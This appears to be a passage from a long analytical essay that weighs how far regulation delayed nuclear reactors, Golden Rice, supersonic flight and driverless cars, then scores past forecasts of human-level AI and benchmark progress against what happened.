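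Recent reforms show that a faster review can achieve little by itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, and approved construction in March 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. But TerraPower had already postponed the opening by at least two years in 2022, because the only commercial supplier of its fuel was Russian. In October 2026 the NRC also issued a rule intended to settle most contested hearings in about a year, down from the several years they had often taken. The safety standards stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), so any time the rule saves can be counted as regulatory delay.

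### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the prototype in 2000, and in July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow the rice.

Potrykus blamed regulation for most of the wait. In 2010 he wrote in *Nature* that the rice had been ready in the laboratory by 1999 and would probably reach the market in 2012. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that Indians had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over the previous decade. They reasoned that a government that turned down such large health benefits must have believed that approval carried large costs. For India, those perceived costs had to be at least $199 million a year to explain the delay.

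That estimate treats the crop as available from the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The prototype contained so little beta-carotene that people would have had to eat unrealistic amounts of the rice. In 2005, researchers at the company Syngenta reported a version with up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers wanted, and the first line they chose yielded poorly in field trials. In 2016, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued that the rice still wasn't ready and that activists had done little to delay it. Activists destroyed a Philippine test field in 2013, but by then breeders were already having trouble with yields.

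The developers applied for Philippine approval of a different line in 2017, so the official process took about four and a half of the 21 years. Rules also slowed the earlier work, because breeders needed permission for each field trial and had to commit early to one line to avoid repeating expensive safety tests. Technical readiness was probably the main limit until 2017, though regulation contributed to the slow progress. If so, most of the loss that Wesseler and Zilberman calculated would have happened even under lighter rules.

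Since then, the main obstacle has been legal permission. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the 2021 permit, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the judges cited the constitutional right to health and the protection of the environment. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already cleared the rice, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still considering the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025). A forecaster who correctly predicted the 2021 approval would still have been wrong to expect farmers to be growing the rice freely in 2025.

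The same court order covered an eggplant that produces its own insecticide, which is a clearer example of regulatory delay. An Indian company developed it, and India's expert committee cleared it in 2009, but the environment minister blocked it a few months later. Bangladesh approved the crop in 2013, and farmers there planted it in 2014. A decade later, Indian farmers still couldn't legally plant it. The crop was ready and farmers in Bangladesh wanted it, so lack of approval was clearly what kept Indian farmers from planting it.

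### Supersonic flight

Aircraft flying faster than sound create shock waves that people on the ground hear as sonic booms. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by producing more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with them. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom.

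The ban didn't apply over the oceans, so we can see how supersonic airliners did where they were legal. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 of the British-French Concorde, but only British Airways and Air France bought any, and they flew fourteen. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many people, and it couldn't cross the Pacific without stopping. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on the New York route, but taxpayers had paid for the development and most of the cost of the aircraft. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

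The Soviet Union allowed supersonic flight over land and had no environmental movement strong enough to stop it. Its Tupolev Tu-144 began carrying passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977. The service ended after 55 passenger flights because the aircraft was unreliable and used too much fuel.

These examples suggest that cost was the main limit on the first generation. However, a large American market might have paid for a better second generation. Flights between New York and Los Angeles would have been an obvious use, and longer production runs would have lowered the price of each aircraft. The ban prevented anyone from trying this, so although we can be fairly sure that cost limited Concorde, we are much less sure what could have followed it.

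The United States is now reversing the ban. President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it in June 2025, and a year later the agency proposed to allow any flight whose boom raises air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was close to 2 pounds per square foot. An aircraft can comply by flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, where the shock waves can bend upwards before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic showed this in 2025 with a small test jet, the XB-1 (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). The method works up to about 1.3 times the speed of sound, which is roughly 50 percent faster than an ordinary airliner.

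Despite the change in the law, airlines still have no supersonic airliner to fly. In 2017 Boom expected to carry its first passengers in 2023, and it has missed that date by at least three years. The ban can't explain the delay, because Boom had planned to fly over oceans. The company has had to design its own engine since Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, so the limits today are technical readiness and money.

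### Self-driving cars

Around 2016, several companies expected driverless cars to be in wide use by about 2020.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people could use them within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020 |
| Ford | 2016 | Driverless taxis in large numbers in 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
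| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021 | Human drivers still gave nearly all of them |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car |

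American states are a good test of whether regulation delayed self-driving cars because their rules differed widely. Arizona's governor told state agencies in 2015 to support self-driving tests, and in 2018 he allowed cars with nobody at the wheel if companies certified that they met a few conditions. Texas passed a law in 2017 that permitted driverless cars and stopped cities from adding their own restrictions. Companies still didn't have cars they trusted to drive the public around. Waymo's October 2020 service covered only some suburbs of Phoenix, and Cruise started carrying passengers without drivers in Austin at the end of 2022, five years after the Texas law took effect.

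Some companies still had much work to do on self-driving cars in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, and the human safety driver wasn't watching the road.

Regulation caused some delay in California. Waymo first carried its own staff through San Francisco without a driver in March 2022, and the state let it charge the public for such rides at all hours in August 2023. The rules therefore delayed paid service by at most 17 months, part of which Waymo spent testing. Regulators also suspended Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. In places such as New York, where the law has required a human driver, regulation may now be the main obstacle.

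Waymo reported in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to get around parts of several American and Chinese cities, but most cities still have none. Until about 2020, the main limit was that the technology wasn't ready. The evidence for this is better than in the other cases because companies missed their target dates in states that already allowed driverless cars. Since then, expansion has depended on money and on testing in each new city. Ford and GM gave up on driverless taxis because of the time and money they would take.

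### Projects nobody starts

In all four cases, somebody had at least built a prototype. Hall's argument also covers projects that nobody began because investors expected regulators to block or delay them. An investor compares the cost of development, *K*, with the expected value of the product today:

*p* × *V* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

Here *V* is what the product will be worth when it goes on sale, *T* is the number of years until then, *r* is the annual return she could earn elsewhere, and *p* is the chance of approval. Suppose development costs $1 billion, the product would be worth $4 billion, and she could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. With a launch in five years and certain approval, the project is worth about $2.5 billion today. Five more years of expected delay reduce that to $1.5 billion, which still covers the development cost. If she also gives approval only a 50 percent chance, the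 value falls to about $0.8 billion, which is less than the development cost. She then doesn't invest, and no agency records a delay because no company applies for approval.

A 2011 industry survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new genetically modified trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and paperwork. A company can recover that from maize or soybeans but is unlikely to recover it from a minor vegetable. This is consistent with the dominance of a few large crops among those that are genetically modified. However, the other $100 million or so would discourage work on minor vegetables even if approval were free.

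Uncertainty about future rules can deter investors as much as strict rules can. In 1978 the FAA said it would not certify new supersonic aircraft that exceeded the airport noise limits for subsonic aircraft. It proposed specific limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 for more research, and made a new proposal in 2020. An engineer starting a design in 1995 couldn't have known what noise limit the aircraft would have to meet. That may have discouraged some companies, but Boom's founder still started the company in 2014, when the ban on supersonic flight over land was also in force.

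The effect is hard to measure because nobody knows which of the projects that didn't happen would have succeeded. Companies' own explanations don't settle the question, because companies have an interest in blaming regulators and often have several reasons to stop a project. In 2024 GM shelved the Origin, a driverless van without a steering wheel that needed an exemption from federal safety standards. GM blamed regulatory uncertainty, but also said that an ordinary car would cost much less.

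Comparing investment before and after a rule change is more promising, but other influences on investment can change at the same time. Liu and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft want nuclear power for their data centres, so easier licensing will not be the only possible explanation if investment in American reactors rises after the reforms of 2025 and 2026. Clear rules can also attract investors, so the number of rules is a poor measure of how much regulation deters investment.

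The FAA had the same difficulty when it estimated the benefits of ending the supersonic ban. It expects the main benefit to be regulatory certainty that encourages companies to develop new aircraft, but it did not estimate the dollar value of this. It could only put a figure on the savings from processing fewer applications for special flights, which were about $2.4 million.

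## The record of AI timeline forecasts

Nobody needs a permit to write an intelligent computer program, so the accuracy of forecasts of human-level AI has depended mostly on how well people judged the technology. The best-known early forecasts predicted it decades too soon. In the last ten years, forecasts of AI performance on particular tests have more often been too cautious, though some prominent forecasters still expected too much too soon.

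### Early dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That forecast is now at least 41 years late, since no machine can do everything a nurse or a plumber does. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

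In 1950 Alan Turing made a measurable forecast, that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner 30 percent of the time in a five-minute conversation. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33 percent of the judges at a London event in 2014, and GPT-4 passed the same mark more convincingly in 2023. Turing's date was therefore 14 years too early, or 23 if the 2014 result doesn't count.

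People remember these forecasts partly because they failed so badly. Typical researchers seem to have been more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey published in 1973 in which most respondents expected something like human-level AI to take at least fifty years.

### The 95 published predictions

A systematic collection is a fairer test than a few quotations. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about the dangers of AI, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed them. Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the volunteer gradings of Kurzweil, reduced each prediction to one year:

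- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2020 to 2045" would become 2032.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he took that year.
- If the source collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

Some wording still required a guess. "Within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint of fifteen years, or a single date thirty years away.

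Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. The most common predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. These made up 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39 percent). The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They found little support for the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives.

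In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had read as identifying experts marked predictions that relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions in different ways. The data therefore don't show that experts and non-experts forecast alike, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

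The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only fairly short forecasts could have failed by 2012. Twenty years is a natural round number to choose, and a twenty-year forecast made in 2010 cannot fail until 2030.

Even allowing for these criticisms, experts disagree widely, and if their dates differ by fifty years, most of them must be far off. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a good reason to expect this. People become good at judgements they make often and get quick feedback on, and nobody has had that practice or feedback in dating human-level AI. A project that needs only a known amount of work is also easier to forecast than one that needs a new idea. Their example of the latter was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved.

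### Surveys of AI researchers

Published predictions come from people who wanted to announce a date. Survey respondents all answer the same question, and they include people who would not have volunteered a date.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected an even chance by around 2040–2050 of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The computer scientist Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on building general intelligence, a group that tends to give earlier dates. In Walsh's own survey, the non-experts' median date was 2039,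 much earlier than the experts'.

The median respondent in the 2012–2013 poll gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022. It didn't arrive by then, but that is only weak evidence against a 10 percent forecast.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the largest series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 21 percent replied. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. For the 2023 survey, it invited authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

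| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

"Can do" here means doing the work without human help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

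The 2023 dates in the table contradict each other. The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, but occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until the question mentioned jobs. Respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers before answering about all occupations, and thinking through these examples may have made full automation seem harder.

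A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Respondents to the 2023 survey who were asked when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50 percent gave an answer 17 years ahead. Those asked for the chance by certain fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057 that gives the two versions equal weight, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

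Survey forecasts can also change quickly even when respondents' expectations for specific abilities barely change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found an even-odds date of 2060 in a survey from late 2019, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Then ChatGPT appeared, and between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the even-odds date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. But for the 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later.

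They also didn't realise how much they disagreed. Only 10 percent thought their date for high-level machine intelligence differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The forecasts of when AI could do every task and every occupation are too far ahead to score, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) checked which of these AI systems had publicly accomplished by February 2023, about six and a half years later. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years ahead.

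| Task | Even-odds date in the 2016 survey | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, seeing only the screen | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | Yes |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2026 | Yes |
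| Answer open-ended factual questions better than experts | 2026 | Yes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | No |

By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done, and 10 were. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. It may have fallen behind the forecasts for some games, such as Angry Birds, because laboratories had little reason to work on them.

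Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and called the experts "in general pretty accurate". Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29). This supports their overall sense of the pace, but gives less support to their judgement about individual tasks. Someone who gave every task the same 28 percent chance, and so expected nine successes, would have scored 0.22.

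Levermore's method partly explains why the experts did so little better than that. He rounded each probability down to 10, 50 or 90 percent. If the experts gave a task a 10 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he counted it as 10 percent at five and a half years, although they probably meant about 25 percent. Six tasks that he counted at 10 percent had happened. Each added (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the experts' total penalty, and together they account for about 70 percent of it.

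As another check, he randomly swapped the forecasts among the tasks, and the score rose to 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The experts' dates therefore did contain some information about which tasks would come first.

Forecasts about mathematics have since proved much less accurate. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that AI would win the Putnam contest by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. A proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was produced with AI in November 2026. The survey question required the AI to work without further human input, so on a strict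 reading, whether the proof counts depends on how much the mathematicians contributed. Even so, the forecast looks more than twenty years too late.

A newer panel's forecast was closer but still cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened fourteen years before that deadline.

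### Benchmarks and the 2022 tournament

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. It gives forecasters a number to predict, which avoids most arguments about wording. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
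| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected the MATH score to reach 50 percent until 2025. They missed partly because of luck, since Google published the model that reached that score on the last day that counted. In the fourth row, by contrast, progress in making image recognition robust was slower than the forecasters expected.

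The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, held a larger tournament in 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened.

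| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. A forecast that put the probability of this outcome at 2.3 percent has a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6 percent has a score of 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1.

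These four misses are serious, but they aren't independent tests. All of them depended on language models improving much faster than people expected in 2022, so anyone surprised by one result was likely to be surprised by the rest.

The forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in military forecasts, which were less accurate for physical equipment than for information systems.

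Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical forecaster in each group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The formulas were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

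### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress, and their forecasts of benchmark scores improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its monthly AI newsletter. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
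|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
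| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, partly because the survey had given people an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that tripling the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The same forecasters expected public concern to rise far more than it did, perhaps because they thought about AI much more than other people did.

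AI forecasts are often wrong even one year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. The report grades its own predictions and gives no probabilities, so the success rate can't show whether the forecasts were overconfident.

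### Forecasts that were too early

The best-documented recent forecast that overestimated the speed of AI progress is "AI 2027", a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over all coding at a leading company in early 2027, then improving themselves until they far exceed human abilities by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's many figures for 2025 with what happened.

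The group calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, so that 1 would mean on schedule and 0.5 would mean half as fast. Averaging over categories gave about 0.65. The results for individual quantities varied widely:

- **Coding benchmark:** The scenario had the SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
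- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Help with AI research:** AI tools sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated how much they were already helping in early 2025.

If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the events the scenario set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. For example, in the scenario, AI starts to take over coding about 21 months after publication, which would become about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65). The group expected growth in computing power to slow, which would push the events back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

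The group had an interest in a good grade, but it chose a stricter average than it could have. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 0.75, because nearly half of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. But the grade covers only the first nine months, and the scenario's most dramatic claims concern 2027. The scenario's figure for 2026 was $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's was about $50 billion, which is close to that figure. In mid-2026 the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier, after moving later during 2025.

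Company leaders have also given dates for AI advances that proved too early, as they did with driverless cars. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. At the end of 2025 AI systems were better than any person at some tasks, but they still failed at work that ordinary employees do. Musk didn't specify a test, so his supporters could dispute the result indefinitely.

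Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast that was easier to check when he said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That wasn't true of the software industry in September 2025, although Amodei later said it was true of many teams at Anthropic. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was right about the direction but too early by months or a few years, depending on whose code is counted.

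Other well-known forecasts haven't come due. The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track and four to be undecided or too early to grade. It judged the prediction that freely available models would fall behind to be clearly wrong.

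### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Recent forecasts of advanced AI differ by many decades, but much of the difference comes from what each forecaster was asked to date.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
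| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Medians of 2029 and the early 2030s from two of its members |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| Anthropic survey, August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect it by 2030 |

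The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the most detailed definition. Its panelists considered an AI system that anyone could buy and that cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.

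The dates of 2050 and 2047 apply only if the milestone is reached this century, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, they gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Both overall estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of different people's answers.

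The panelists were also predicting an opinion, because the question asked when more than half of them would agree that such AI exists. Experts might be slow to agree even after it arrived. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it had presented one such question misleadingly.

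The panel's milestone excludes physical work, so it should be easier to reach than the one in the AI Impacts survey, yet the panel's date is slightly later. This may be because the panel's milestone requires a commercial product and agreement among experts, or because the panel's members are more sceptical than AI researchers in general. It is unclear which explanation is right, since nobody asked both groups the same question.

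Anthropic asked about something narrower, since an AI could make one Nobel-level discovery and still be unable to do most office jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of people who expect such a discovery by 2030, so the 91 percent figure is not a probability estimate. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees took part, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

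The two groups differed much more about their own work. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The staff know the technology well and can see models before the public does. But they chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress, and they do the kind of work that AI has learned fastest. Both facts could lead them to overestimate AI's progress in other occupations.

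Both surveys took place before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the answers may already be out of date. The panel forecast the longest software tasks that an AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. METR, the research organisation that makes these measurements, defines a task's length as the time it takes human experts. The longest tasks were 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth expected by December had appeared in under three weeks.

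Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that forecast dates for human-level AI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They consider this agreement across methods a meaningful signal, but the methods aren't fully independent, because the forecasters all follow the same news. They also found that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

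### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over

The results so far don't support choosing forecasters of human-level AI by how well they predicted benchmark scores. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with views about the risk of AI or other catastrophes by 2100. The tournament is only indirect evidence, because it compared views on risk, not dates for human-level AI, and most of its questions had nothing to do with AI.

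Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, both expected benchmark scores to rise, but they disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil expects human-level AI to take several decades, mainly because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of how close it is. A year of rising scores therefore can't settle their disagreement.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. RE-Bench consists of seven research problems with clear goals and quick feedback. A real research team works with millions of lines of code, runs many tasks at once and often learns only much later whether an idea was good. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although the tools scored well on coding benchmarks. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent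 said AI doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved in the meantime, but the survey relied on people's own impressions, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real.

Predicting economic effects seems to be another separate skill. The 2025 forecasters were fairly accurate about benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Revenue is a limited measure of economic effect, because it measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce.

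Forecasts of economic growth depend on further assumptions. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's expectations into an economic model. According to the Korean summary, the median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent, which would be the fastest growth since the Second World War. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves on a task contributed more to the gap than any other factor, and someone could be wrong about those time savings even if they predicted every benchmark score correctly.

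Some questions from the 2022 tournament will test timeline forecasts more directly in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

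## Approval and testing of AI systems

Most forecasts of human-level AI are about what AI will be able to do. A forecast of when people will use it also has to allow for testing and approval. Approval has so far delayed general-purpose AI very little, because companies in the United States and Europe can release a chatbot without asking a regulator first. Some uses need approval, such as diagnosing patients or, in many places, operating a car without a driver. In 2026 developers also voluntarily held back some of their strongest models.

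### Chatbots

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 without official approval, and more than a billion people now use AI of this kind. The developer decides how much to test before a release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after about seven months of testing and further training. Microsoft's search engine Bing had been running a version of it since February. The seven months count as validation, and no approval stage followed.

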